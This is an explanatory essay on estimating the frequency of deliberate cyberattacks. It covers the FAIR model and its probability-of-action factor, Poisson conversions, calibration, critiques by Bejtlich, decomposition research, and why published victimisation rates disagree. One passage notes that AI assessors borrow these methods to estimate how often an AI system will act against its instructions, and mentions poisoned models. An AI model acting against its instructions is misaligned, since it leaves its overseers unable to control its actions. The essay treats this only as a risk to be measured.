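# Estimating how often deliberate attacks happen: cyber risk models, their critics, and rates for AI misbehavior

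## What does it mean to give a deliberate act a rate?

Cyber risk quantification means estimating how often an organization will suffer losses through its computer systems, and how large those losses will be. Companies use the estimates to decide which safeguards are worth their cost, and insurers use them to set premiums. Some losses come from accidents, but many come from deliberate attacks, such as when thieves copy customer records or gangs lock a firm's files and demand a ransom. Estimating yearly losses from these attacks therefore requires a number for how often somebody will choose to attack.

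Engineers have long estimated failure rates for machines. They can learn how often a pump fails by running many pumps and counting the breakdowns. Burglary is different because a burglar decides whether to act. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a standard that defines the terms of the best-known cyber risk model, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), handles this difference with a single factor, the probability of action. A tornado that reaches a house always acts on it, but a person who reaches an unlocked door may walk on, so the analyst must estimate this probability for people and other "thinking" agents. The estimate gives the burglar a number but doesn't settle what that number means.

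### Rates, probabilities and exposure

A rate, or frequency, is the expected number of events per unit of time or per opportunity. Unlike a probability, it can be larger than one, as when a bank expects three attempted frauds a year. A probability means little unless you know the period it covers. In *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) criticize the textbook formula in which risk equals the probability of a loss times its size. The formula ignores time and reduces everything that might happen to a single trial with two outcomes, loss or no loss. For events that can happen only once, The Open Group replaces the rate with the probability that the event happens within a set number of months.

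Exposure is the number of firms, machines or opportunities at risk. Fifty burglaries in a year make a rate of 0.05 per house per year among 1,000 houses, but 0.0005 among 100,000. The rate depends just as much on what counts as one event. In the FAIR Institute's interview *State of the FAIR Movement* (2024), FAIR's creator Jack Jones observed that most security staff, if asked how often phishing threatens their organization, would answer hundreds or thousands of times a day, because they count emails. Jones would get a far lower rate from the same inbox, because he would count campaigns, each made up of many emails, and leave out messages aimed only at an employee's own bank account.

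Multiplying the rate by the average loss per event gives the expected yearly loss. At a rate of 0.05 a year and an average loss of $200,000, that comes to $10,000 a year. But in most years the firm loses nothing, and occasionally it loses something like $200,000.

The Poisson distribution is the usual way to convert a yearly rate r into the chance of at least one event. If the year is divided into n short slices, each with an independent chance r/n of an event, the chance of no event all year is (1 − r/n)^n, which approaches e^(−r) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one event is therefore 1 − e^(−r). The current version of the model, the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), equates one event in 20 years with a 5% yearly probability. Treating the rate as a probability is accurate enough for rare events, since a rate of 0.05 gives about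 4.9%, but it fails when events are common. A rate of 1 gives 63%, and a rate of 3 gives 95%.

The conversion assumes that events are independent and that the rate is constant. If the rate changes on a known schedule, the analyst can add it up over the year and use the total. Deliberate acts can violate the assumptions in ways that are harder to correct for. A burglar who found a house easy to rob may return. Böhme and colleagues point out that a flaw in widely used software exposes many firms to the same attack at once. The Open Group nonetheless assumes that FAIR's factors are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no draw affects another and all come from the same unchanging distribution.

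### Three meanings of one number

Suppose a consultant tells a hospital that its rate of ransomware attacks is 0.05 a year. The consultant may mean that, over the long run, hospitals like this one suffer about 50 attacks per 1,000 hospitals per year. Anyone with good records can check that claim by counting, though people can still disagree about which hospitals are "like this one".

The figure may instead express a degree of belief about this particular hospital. After looking at its staff, old software and backups, the consultant regards 5% as fair odds for a bet on an attack in the coming year. Another consultant who knows different things may give 15% without either having miscounted. Most of the figures in a FAIR analysis of a single firm are of this sort, and The Open Group insists that such an estimate is "never a prediction" of whether the event will happen. It compares the estimate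 to the odds in a dice game, where nobody knows which roll will come up but it is still useful to know that the chance is 1 in 36. This is a good reason to want a probability but a weaker reason to think one is available, because the 1 in 36 follows from the symmetry of the dice, and an attack on a hospital has no such symmetry.

Checking a degree of belief also takes longer than the standard implies. The Open Group's example is a 10% to 20% chance that an earthquake will damage a data center, an estimate it says observers will find accurate or inaccurate after one, five, ten or twenty years. One year provides almost no evidence, because even at 20%, four years in five would pass without damage. Twenty years without damage would be better evidence that the estimate was too high, since the probability of that is about 4% if the true yearly chance is 15% and about 36% if it is 5%. But few firms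 keep the same computers, or face the same attackers, for twenty years. In practice, testing an analyst's beliefs means collecting many of them, about many firms, and checking whether the events the analyst rated at 10% happen about a tenth of the time.

Finally, a listener may take the 0.05 as a prediction of one actor's choice, a 5% chance that a certain gang will pick this hospital this year. That prediction depends on what the gang wants, what it knows about the hospital, and which other targets it has, so the count and the hospital's general characteristics are not enough to support it. A count over 1,000 hospitals can be sound even if the forecaster knows nothing about any one gang.

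### Unpredictable singly, regular in aggregate

The total number of attacks can be regular even if each attacker decides freely or for reasons nobody else can see. If 1,000 firms each have an independent attack rate of 0.05 a year, any one firm will nearly always get through the year without an attack, and no one can say which firms will be the exceptions. The total has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 50), so in most years it falls between 36 and 64. An insurer that covers all 1,000 firms can plan around that total without understanding any of the attackers.

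An early official example applies the same reasoning to employees. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979), written for United States federal agencies, describes a payment system in which staff can change the address on a check with little risk of detection. Somewhere between a hundred and a thousand people know this. The Bureau reasoned that fraud must be much more frequent than once in thirty years and probably much less frequent than once in ten days. It suggested once in three years if one or two hundred people know of the weakness, and once in a hundred days if nearly a thousand do. Both estimates work out to roughly two to four frauds per year for every thousand people who know, so they differ mainly because the number of people differs. The Bureau supplied no data for these figures and appealed to common sense, so they are degrees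 of belief, even though they can be written as rates in a population.

Elsewhere in the same guideline, the Bureau advised analysts to leave the integrity of individual employees out of the calculation, since nobody can know what debts, jealousies or troubles at home are weighing on a person. The Bureau rightly saw no conflict between this advice and the check-fraud estimate. The estimate requires only that a few people in a large group will give in to temptation, and analysts don't need to know which ones.

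One condition for this regularity is that the decisions are more or less separate. Suppose the 1,000 firms all run the same program, and once in twenty years an attacker finds a flaw in it and hits every firm. The average is still 50 attacks a year, but nineteen of the years have none and one has 1,000. Böhme and colleagues also distinguish opportunistic attackers, who send the same attack to many targets and do not care which ones fall for it, from attackers who select a victim and tailor the method to it. They consider probabilities a better fit for opportunistic attacks, and recommend worst-case analysis and game theory for targeted ones.

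The other condition is that the circumstances of the choice stay the same. The National Bureau of Standards would raise its estimate of check fraud where managers tolerate a certain amount of dishonesty, and it named small rewards and the fear of getting caught as the best deterrents. So the rate depends as much on the setting as on the people in it. Critics of the whole practice argue that an attacker who watches the defender and adapts has no stable rate.

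### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Two things can make next year's number of attacks hard to predict. The first is chance variation, which further study would not reduce. Even if an analyst knew for certain that a firm's rate was 2 attacks a year, the firm would have about a 14% chance of no attacks in a given year and about a 5% chance of five or more.

The other is the analyst's lack of knowledge about the rate. Evidence reduces it, but a single firm's history provides little. Ten years without an attack have a probability of 82% if the rate is 0.02, 61% if it is 0.05, and still 5% if it is 0.3, so a decade without attacks is compatible with rates that differ fifteenfold. A thousand firm-years with 50 attacks would give the rate to within about 15%, provided that the firms are similar enough to pool. When the rate is uncertain, putting its average into the Poisson formula also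 gives the wrong probability. An analyst who thinks a firm's rate is equally likely to be 0 or 2 has an average rate of 1, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one attack. The correct probability is 43%, half of the 86% for a rate of 2. The FAIR Institute asks analysts to account for this uncertainty by using ranges or distributions for both inputs and results.

An analyst still needs some basis for drawing a range. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. (Cyber analysts use "risk" more loosely, for the frequency and size of future los, whether or not anyone can measure them well.) An urn with 50 red and 50 black balls presents a risk in Knight's sense, while an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions is closer to uncertainty. Daniel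 Ellsberg made this pair of urns famous in 1961 by pointing out that most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability can justify that preference, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the two must add up to one.

Scholars have long disputed whether Knight's second category exists. Those who treat probability as degree of belief argue that a person who must act will act as if some probability were right, and may as well state it. Their opponents answer that a number given without evidence can make a guess look like a measurement. Deliberate attacks fall on both sides of Knight's line. Bulk phishing is much like the known urn because it has many senders and a vast number of targets. A foreign intelligence service's decision whether to sabotage a particular power station next year does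 not resemble the urn, and an analyst who assigns 0.05 to both is using the same notation for two very different states of knowledge.

### From annual loss expectancy to cyber insurance

The people who first tried to measure computer security knew that their numbers were weak. According to Boise State University's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter, a Defense Science Board panel led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation had reported by 1970 that the security of a system was hard to quantify. Two RAND researchers derived formulas for the risk but had too little data to make much use of them. At a workshop in 1972, a group that included Robert Courtney of IBM proposed a simpler method. The group listed six risks (the destruction, disclosure or modification of data, each either intentional or accidental) and suggested estimating a probability and a cost for each, so deliberate acts and accidents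 were part of the same calculation from the beginning.

Courtney's method became the basis of the 1979 guideline, in which the National Bureau of Standards told agencies to multiply the estimated cost of each harmful event by its estimated yearly frequency. Agencies were to work in orders of magnitude, on a scale from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. A $100,000 loss expected once in three years comes to about $30,000 a year. The result is usually called annual loss expectancy, a term Susan Reed had already used in the Bureau's 1977 interim report, *Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis*. In *How Much Is Enough*, an essay from the early 2000s, Soo Hoo objected that the single figure hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. A thousand losses of $100 each year and one loss of $10 million each century both come to $100,000 a year, but only the second is likely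 to be ruinous.

Jones began work on FAIR in 2001 as head of information security at the insurer Nationwide, according to the FAIR Institute's *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk*. An executive had asked him how much risk, in money terms, the security budget would remove. Jones looked up "risk" in a dictionary, settled on "exposure to loss", and then split frequency and magnitude into the factors that drive them. FAIR keeps these two ingredients of annual loss expectancy, but an analyst can also report the result as a probability, such as a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next year. This partly answers Soo Hoo's objection. The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, took up the model after a member proposed it in 2007. The FAIR Institute's *What Is Open FAIR and Who Is The Open Group* dates the first standard to January 2009, and a second standard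 and a certification program to late 2013. More than 1,700 people held the certificate by May 2025, according to The Open Group's *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (2025).

Insurance grew less steadily. Soo Hoo thought it inevitable that insurers would accumulate enough claims to build actuarial tables, as they had in other lines of business, and that firms would eventually have security ratings and premiums based on them. But the market of the 1990s had few buyers and few claims. Böhme and colleagues recount that insurers took the lack of claims as a sign that risk was building toward a "cyber hurricane", and that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s. Laws requiring firms to report data breaches later helped revive demand, and industry estimates from 2015 and 2016 put yearly premiums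 at $2 billion and $3.25 billion.

People who assess AI systems now look to this practice because they too must estimate how often people will misuse a system, or how often the system will act against its instructions, before they have many such events to count. Jones told the FAIR Institute that FAIR can handle any adverse scenario involving AI, but Jones's examples were poisoned or biased models and hallucinations, none of which requires the system to choose anything.

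## How does FAIR estimate how often attacks cause losses?

FAIR breaks an attack into three stages: the attacker comes within reach of something valuable, decides to act, and gets past the defenses. The analyst estimates a number for each stage and multiplies them to get the loss event frequency, which is the expected number of times a year that attacks of this kind cause a loss. The FAIR Institute defines each stage in version 3.0 of the model.

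A FAIR analysis covers one scenario at a time, such as criminals copying the records in a firm's customer database. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, which tells analysts how to apply the model, warns against scenarios that combine different kinds of loss, or groups of attackers who differ greatly in skill or in how often they attack. For example, if a scenario included both office cleaners and foreign spies, a single rate would not accurately describe either group.

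### From contact to loss

Contact frequency is how often per year an attacker is in a position to act against the asset. For example, a criminal is in contact with a web application if they know it exists and can reach it over the network. Multiplying contact frequency by the probability of action gives the threat event frequency, the number of attempted attacks per year. Agee notes in *FAIR Terminology 101* that learners often confuse this with the loss event frequency. A failed attack on a web server counts as a threat event but not as a loss event.

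Susceptibility is the chance that an attempt causes a loss. Analysts can derive it by comparing the attacker's threat capability (skill and resources) with the asset's resistance strength. The FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* compares the two factors to a weight hanging from a rope, which snaps if the weight exceeds its strength. The comparison requires a common unit, so FAIR measures both factors in attacker percentiles. An attacker at the 75th percentile is more capable than three-quarters of all attackers, and a control with a resistance of 80 stops all attackers below the 80th percentile and none above it.

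Attackers vary and so do controls (some customers choose better passwords than others), so each factor gets a range. The frequency side of the model then comes down to three lines:

Threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

Susceptibility = the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength

Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Analysts don't have to estimate every factor. The Open Group advises them to work as high in this structure as their data allow. A firm with good records of past losses can estimate the loss event frequency directly, and a firm that has counted both attempts and losses can divide the number of losses by the number of attempts to get the susceptibility. The lower factors are useful when such records are missing, when the defenses have changed since the records began, or when the firm wants to compare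 controls it has not yet bought.

### A worked example

Suppose criminals come into contact with a firm's customer database 20 times a year and act on 10% of those occasions, or twice a year. Their capability is spread evenly between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and the database's resistance is spread evenly between 70 and 90. Half of the criminals can beat a resistance of 70, a quarter can beat 80, and none can beat 90. The average is 25%, so the loss event frequency is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 a year. The Poisson formula then gives a 39% chance of at least one loss in the coming year.

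The firm now adds a second login step, which raises resistance to between 80 and 90. Susceptibility falls to 12.5% and the loss rate to 0.25 a year. An analyst comparing the step's cost with its benefit would credit it with preventing one loss every four years.

That credit assumes that criminals keep attacking as often as before. If the extra step deters half of them, the rate falls further, to 0.125. But if the firm feels safer and moves more records into the database, criminals who find it might think it worth attacking twice as often. The rate would then return to 0.5, and the new control would not have reduced how often losses happen.

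| Case | Probability of action | Attempts per year | Susceptibility | Losses per year | Chance of a loss within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original defenses | 10% | 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Second login step, same behavior | 10% | 2 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| Second login step, criminals twice as willing | 20% | 4 | 12.5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Second login step, criminals half as willing | 5% | 1 | 12.5% | 0.125 | 12% |

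The analyst has to choose among the last three rows by judging how criminals will respond, because the arithmetic is equally valid in each. In this example, that choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

### How the attacker's choice enters the model

FAIR accounts for the attacker's choice of whether to act. The FAIR Institute derives the probability that a rational attacker will act from the value they expect to gain, the effort they expect it to take, and the risk they expect to face. A footnote adds that not all attackers are rational. In The Open Group's examples, storing fewer personal records in one place lowers the value of a break-in, encrypting a database raises the effort, and cameras around a cash machine raise the risk of getting caught.

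All three are perceptions, so a control can deter only attackers who know about it. In the Risk.net article *Modelling cyber risk*, a senior risk manager suggested that a large bank with inadequate defenses might still attract few attacks as long as criminals believed it was strong. The manager pointed out that recent payment network frauds had been concentrated on banks in emerging markets.

However, neither standard gives an equation for turning value, effort and risk into a probability, so the analyst has to enter the probability of action directly. If an analyst raises the resistance strength in a FAIR spreadsheet, the susceptibility changes, but the probability of action stays the same unless the analyst changes it too. Many controls should change both. The Open Group lists hardening an asset as a deterrent, because opportunistic attackers tend to move on to easier targets, but it acknowledges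 that measuring deterrence is "often challenging".

In practice, analysts seldom estimate the factor. Tucker (2025), in *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources*, a draft from the FAIR Institute, reports that most estimate the threat event frequency directly, partly because a firm cannot tell from its own logs what attackers were deciding. A count of past attempts reflects attackers' decisions about the old defenses. It may therefore work well for forecasting next year if nothing changes, but it is less useful for estimating the value of a new defense, which is often what the firm wants to know.

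The multiplication is also correct only if willingness and skill are unrelated. Suppose that in the original example only criminals above the 80th percentile ever act. They make up a quarter of the criminals in contact with the database and act 40% of the time. The average probability of action is still 10%, so there are still two attempts a year. But three-quarters of the attempts now succeed, so the loss rate is 1.5 a year, three times the 0.5 that an analyst would get by multiplying correct averages.

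The Open Group lets analysts flag one form of this problem by labeling a low loss rate "unstable" if it is low only because few people attempt the attack. Its example is a rogue database administrator. Few administrators attack their own organizations, but most organizations could do little to stop one who did, so the loss rate would rise if more of them tried.

### Ranges, calibration and simulation

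For each input, The Open Group asks the analyst for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

Finding such a range takes practice, which FAIR trainers call calibration. The analyst starts with absurd limits, such as 10 to 300 feet for the wingspan of a Boeing 787, and narrows them until they are no longer absurd. The analyst then checks the range with a test that The Open Group takes from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. The test is an imagined choice between two bets that each pay $1,000. One wins if the true value lies inside the range, and the other wins if a wheel stops on the black part, which covers 90% of it. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range, while one who prefers to bet on the range can narrow it. The test matches the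 range to the analyst's confidence but can't show whether that confidence is justified.

To describe how likely the values within a range are, FAIR analysts often use the PERT distribution, a smooth hump named after a 1958 project-planning technique. The analyst supplies a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and in the distribution's usual form the average is (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. For example, an analyst might estimate 10 to 38 contacts a year, with 18 most likely, which averages 20, and a probability of action of 4% to 20%, with 9% most likely, which averages 10%.

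Multiplying the two minimums and the two maximums would give between 0.4 and 7.6 attempts a year. That range is too wide, because the two factors are unlikely to be at their extremes together. A Monte Carlo simulation instead draws a random value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. With these inputs, about nine results in ten fall between 0.9 and 3.5 attempts. *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2019) describes the remaining steps. Each trial multiplies the attempts by the susceptibility to get a loss rate, then draws a whole number of losses from a Poisson distribution with that rate. It then draws a cost for each loss and adds the costs to get a total for the year. Together, the trials produce a spread of possible yearly totals.

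The FAIR Institute calls it a misperception that FAIR requires expert estimates or PERT distributions. Analysts may use security logs, industry surveys, insurance claims or any other data they have, with whatever statistical method suits them. The choice of distribution affects the result. In the worked example, capability and resistance were spread evenly over their ranges, which gave a susceptibility of 25%. If the analyst instead gives both factors PERT distributions over the same ranges, with the most likely values in the middle, the susceptibility falls to about 13%. This lowers the estimate by almost exactly as much as the second login step does, even though the firm has added no protection.

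A PERT distribution never produces a value below its minimum or above its maximum. If an analyst enters the ends of a 90% range as the minimum and maximum, the simulation leaves out the 10% of cases the analyst expected to fall outside it, including the years with the most attacks.

Another choice is what a range represents. Resistance of 70 to 90 could mean that some accounts have better protection than others, or that all have the same protection and the analyst doesn't know how good it is. Both readings give an average loss rate of 0.5. The chance of ten years without a loss is below 1% under the first reading, but about 10% under the second, because the true rate could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A simulation that draws a new resistance for every attempt uses the first reading, whether or not the analyst intended it.

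### The guesswork objection

Richard Bejtlich raised the best-known objection to FAIR in August 2007, after reading an introduction to it. In *Thoughts on FAIR*, a post on his security blog TaoSecurity, he asked whether breaking a large problem into small ones and guessing their answers solves the large problem any more accurately.

In the introduction's example, a bank executive keeps a password on a sticky note where the cleaning crew can read it. The introduction rated the frequency of attempts as low, reasoning that cleaners are generally honest, and the crew's capability as medium. Bejtlich asked whether anyone had checked how often spies infiltrate cleaning crews, whether this crew had passed background checks, and why its capability was not also rated low. A sticky note obviously offers no protection, but it is much harder to judge how well a new firewall will resist attacks that change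 every week.

In a follow-up post, TaoSecurity's *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), Bejtlich used Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration to show that a model needs both the right formula and inputs that aren't arbitrary. He left open whether FAIR's formula was right but saw no sign that FAIR required non-arbitrary inputs. A 1970s study of nuclear reactor safety, by contrast, had combined expert judgment with records from the nuclear and other industries. One reader replied that nobody serious would enter arbitrary numbers when they could enter their best guess. Another answered that people in security know too little for their best guesses to be distinguishable from arbitrary numbers.

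This complaint applies most to capability percentiles. The FAIR Institute itself describes capability as an abstract measurement rather than an empirical one. In *The Trouble with TCAPS*, a webinar for security staff, Brockway (2021) called the threat and its capabilities among the most formidable variables in any risk framework. To observe a percentile, someone would have to list all attackers, including those who failed or never tried, and rank them. Tucker suggests using forensic reports, profiles of known gangs, and exercises in which hired testers imitate them. These sources show what a particular group can do, but they provide little evidence about what fraction of all attackers is less capable.

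Small errors in the percentiles can also change the loss rate a lot. If the criminals in the worked example range from the 55th to the 95th percentile instead of the 50th to the 90th, susceptibility rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the loss rate rises by half. It is hard to think of evidence that would distinguish the two ranges. Percentiles also stay the same when a new tool makes every attacker more capable, so the analyst has to remember to lower the resistance of every control instead. An engineer avoids this problem with a rope by weighing the load and testing the rope separately.

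### Jones's replies

Jones's main reply is that FAIR aims for accuracy rather than precision. At a banking conference, he told banks to "get over this notion of precision" (Risk.net, *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*). *Richard Bejtlich's Quantum State* (2009), an earlier reply to Bejtlich by another FAIR user, borrowed Jones's picture of two targets. On one, the shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye. On the other, they scatter around it, which is how FAIR's estimates are supposed to behave.

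In the FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just "Guessing"?*, Jones describes asking audience members to guess how tall Jones is. They usually said about six feet and wouldn't bet $1,000 on it, but they would bet their lives that Jones was between one inch and ten feet tall. They had no new information, but the range let them be honest about how little they knew. Jones places guesses and estimates on a continuum. Making an estimate takes more thought and involves examining assumptions, and the result is usually a range.

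This is a good answer to the charge of false precision, but only a partial answer to Bejtlich. The Open Group counts an estimate as accurate if the true value falls inside the range, so anyone can be accurate by making the range wide enough. A range of 0.01 to 10 losses a year is very likely to be accurate, but it won't help a firm decide whether to buy the login step. The audience could narrow the range for Jones's height because they had seen thousands of adults and were looking at Jones, but nobody has observed the population of attackers in a comparable way.

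Jones anticipated an objection to the comparison with height, and argued that the difference doesn't matter because firms can't avoid measuring risk. The FAIR Institute's *Is Cyber Risk Measurement Just Guessing? -- Part 2* argues that a firm with limited money must decide which risks to deal with first, which means comparing them, and that any comparison requires some kind of measurement. An expert who rates a risk as "medium" has no more data than one who gives a range, and relies on a private model that nobody can inspect. In Part 3, Jones accepted that complexity can deceive experts and make their estimates less reliable, but maintained that calibrated estimates with simulation would always improve on qualitative ratings.

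The argument works against people who prefer to rate risks as high, medium or low. It works less well against someone who estimates the loss rate directly as a range, without the other factors, because that person also has a numerical estimate. Bejtlich asked whether the extra factors make the estimate any better.

The stronger argument for the extra factors is that they expose the reasoning. In *Attacking FAIR*, Jones says the model lets you "show your homework" when an executive questions a result. The Open Group requires analysts to record their main assumptions and the source of each estimate. Two analysts who disagree about the loss rate can look for the factor on which they differ and, if they can't settle it, run the calculation both ways to see whether it matters. Bejtlich's own critique illustrates the benefit. He could ask why the cleaners' capability was medium only because the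 author had written it down. But a reader who can see all the reasoning behind an estimate may still have no way to tell whether it is right.

### Does splitting the problem help?

Researchers outside security have tested Bejtlich's question directly. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities whose true values were known. Some estimated each quantity in one step, while others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied.

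Splitting the problem into parts improved the estimates for five of the six very large quantities, those in the millions or billions. The typical estimate of yearly car accidents in the United States was off by a factor of 93 when people estimated the total directly, and by a factor of less than 2 when they estimated it in parts. Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities. The error for yearly immigration from Argentina grew from a factor of about 5 to about 47. For that question, people were as unsure about each part as they were about the total, so the parts gave them no better basis for an estimate.

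MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for successfully estimating a total from its parts. The total should be hard to estimate directly, people should know the parts better than the total, and the errors in the parts should not all be in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

FAIR's lower factors often fail the second condition. A security team may know roughly how many break-ins firms like its own suffer, but have almost no idea what percentile the attackers' skill falls in. The third condition is also doubtful, because an analyst who has just read about a spectacular attack may raise the estimates of attackers' contacts, willingness and skill together. Suppose an analyst's estimates of contact frequency, probability of action and susceptibility could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If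 the errors are independent, the product will usually be within a factor of about 3.3 of the true value. If all three errors go in the same direction, it can be off by a factor of eight.

These findings support The Open Group's advice to estimate at the highest level the data allow, and count against going down to percentiles by default. They don't establish how well FAIR works, because the participants were recruited through an advertisement in a student newspaper and their questions had fixed answers that didn't depend on anyone's choices. Splitting an estimate into parts can still be worthwhile when one part is well known, or when the firm needs to see which part a new control would change.

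The case for calibration is similarly mixed. Psychologists have repeatedly found that untrained people give ranges that are too narrow, and that practice with prompt feedback reduces the problem. People can check their answers to questions about wingspans within seconds, but they can't check an estimate of a firm's yearly attack rate that quickly. Skill at estimating wingspans is therefore only some evidence of skill at estimating attack rates.

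### Bayesian networks and machine-level prediction

Several researchers have tried to fix the calculation or find better inputs for it. One approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor is a node whose probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into it, so evidence about one factor updates the others. Le, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied this to electricity grids in *Incorporating FAIR into Bayesian Network for Numerical Assessment of Loss Event Frequencies*. The version of FAIR they used sorted threats into five classes of loss frequency and could not rank threats within a class, so they used a network to calculate numerical frequencies.

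Wang and colleagues rebuilt the whole model as a network. They criticized the software version of FAIR for relying on triangular distributions and on interpolating stored results. They compared FAIR and the network with a simulation of a million trials that used neither shortcut. Both agreed with the simulation in ordinary cases, but the network came closer when the inputs had long tails, meaning that extreme values were more common. This comparison tested how accurately each model computes results from given inputs, not whether those inputs match real attacks. Wang and colleagues also found that FAIR simplifies the contest between attacker and defender, and they showed how to attach a model of the attacker's decision to the network.

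Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues (2022), in *MAGIC*, worked on the inputs instead, objecting that analysts using FAIR often rely on an expert's opinion of how frequent an incident is. Their method calculates the likelihood from questionnaires about the organization's security maturity, complexity, employee awareness and attractiveness as a target. In one version they calculate only the chance of exactly one successful incident, reasoning that the organization will change its defenses afterward and need a new assessment. The questionnaires make the result easier to reproduce, but somebody must still decide how much each answer should count.

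A more recent method, from Peters and Eian's *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), learns from monitoring data to estimate the chance that an individual machine will be part of a security incident in the following week. Peters and Eian work at Mnemonic, a Norwegian company that monitors its clients' computers, and used twelve weeks of data on 110,924 machines at 23 organizations. Each week's data covered every machine's exposure, known weaknesses, security controls and signs of threats, and whether it had an incident that week. A model that combines many decision trees learned from all the earlier weeks to make predictions for the next one.

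Given one machine that later had an incident and one that didn't, the program gave the first a higher probability about 90% of the time. It was also right about more than 99.8% of machines, but a program that always predicted "no incident" would do about as well, because only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.094 percentage points, which is about 70% of that 0.134% rate, so the program is better at ranking machines than at giving the exact rate for each.

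The results also cast doubt on the usual FAIR calculation. The best predictor of an incident was an incident on the same machine the week before, but in a Poisson process with a constant rate, past incidents don't change the chance of new ones. The variance in the total number of affected machines was also about 37 times what it would be if machines were independent, which makes the standard deviation about six times as large. Adding up good probabilities for single machines can therefore badly understate the chance of a week in which many machines are affected. Peters and Eian propose methods for modeling the links between machines but leave testing them to future work.

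Their data also cover only twelve weeks, which is too short to include many rare disasters. The program was trained on incident reports, some of which may not have described real break-ins, and the data left out undetected attacks and unmonitored machines. The predictions became much worse in one of the test weeks. Peters and Eian think that attackers, the organizations' systems or the security team's procedures had probably changed, and recommend constant retraining.

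This method needs no capability percentiles or guesses about the probability of action, because the program is trained on what happened to the machines. In that respect it meets Bejtlich's demand for evidence. But it does not model the attacker's choice, and predicting incidents from last week's conditions is different from estimating what a new defense would do. A program might associate a certain control with fewer incidents, when the reason is that attackers are turning to machines without it. If the firm then installed the control everywhere, the attackers might go elsewhere, give up, or find a way around it, and the past data alone would not show which.

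## Do measured attack rates agree, and do they stay the same?

A firm with few records of its own has to take an attack rate from studies of other firms. This works only if the studies roughly agree on how often attacks happen and next year resembles the years they covered.

Published estimates differ widely. In *Reviewing Estimates of Cybercrime Victimisation and Cyber Risk Likelihood* (2022), Woods and Walter compared 48 studies, whose estimates of the share victimised in a year ranged from under 1% to over 60%. The share was 0.21% of US firms in a count of publicly reported incidents and 66.5% of Belgian firms in a survey. Under the Poisson formula, these correspond to yearly rates of about 0.002 and 1.1. A firm would therefore expect one attack in nearly 500 years using the American figure, or about one a year using the Belgian figure.

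### Three ways to count victims

The studies rely on three calculations. A survey divides the number of respondents who report an attack by the number of respondents. Researchers who work from public records divide the reported incidents by all the firms in the country. Insurance data give the number of claims divided by the number of policyholders. (Premiums offer a less direct estimate, because they have to cover the claims that insurers expect.)

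If 10,000 of a country's 100,000 firms lose money to an attack this year, the true share is 10%, but the three calculations could easily give the following results.

| Calculation | Firms that enter the count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Questionnaires go to 10,000 firms; 200 of the 1,000 victims reply, and 450 of the 9,000 others | 200 / 650 = 31% |
| Public reports | 300 of the 10,000 victims appear in the news or in official registers | 300 / 100,000 = 0.3% |
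| Insurance claims | 500 of the 5,000 policyholders are victims, and 100 of them lose enough to make a claim | 100 / 5,000 = 2% |

The highest estimate is about a hundred times the lowest, even though nobody in the example lied or miscounted. Public records miss most victims because firms prefer to keep quiet and the law usually requires them to report only certain kinds of incident. Insurance claims leave out losses below the deductible, and insured firms may differ from uninsured ones. Surveys can give a rate that is too high or too low, depending on who replies.

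Only 4.9% of the firms that received the Belgian survey answered it. The share of victims among all the firms contacted could therefore be anywhere from 3.3%, if none of the other firms were victims, to 98.4%, if all of them were. A true share of 20% would produce the survey's 66.5% if victims were about eight times as likely to reply as other firms. That is a large difference, but not an absurd one for a questionnaire about cybercrime, and we can't tell from the replies alone whether it existed. But even 3.3% is about 15 times the American figure, so nonresponse can't explain the whole gap.

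Different definitions explain much of the remaining difference. A survey respondent who gets a fraudulent email may truthfully report an attack, but the email will never appear in a public register. In FAIR's terms, the survey then measures something close to threat event frequency, while the register measures a small part of loss event frequency. Publishers also have a stake in the result. A company that sells security products gains when customers believe attacks are common, and it can honestly get a high figure by asking a broad question.

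Woods and Walter found that estimates varied less for specific harms than for vague categories. A manager knows whether the firm paid a ransom, but has to decide what counts as a "cyber incident". The finding supports FAIR's rule of analyzing one scenario at a time. An analyst who needs a rate for ransomware should use studies of ransomware rather than studies of incidents in general, even if the general studies have larger samples.

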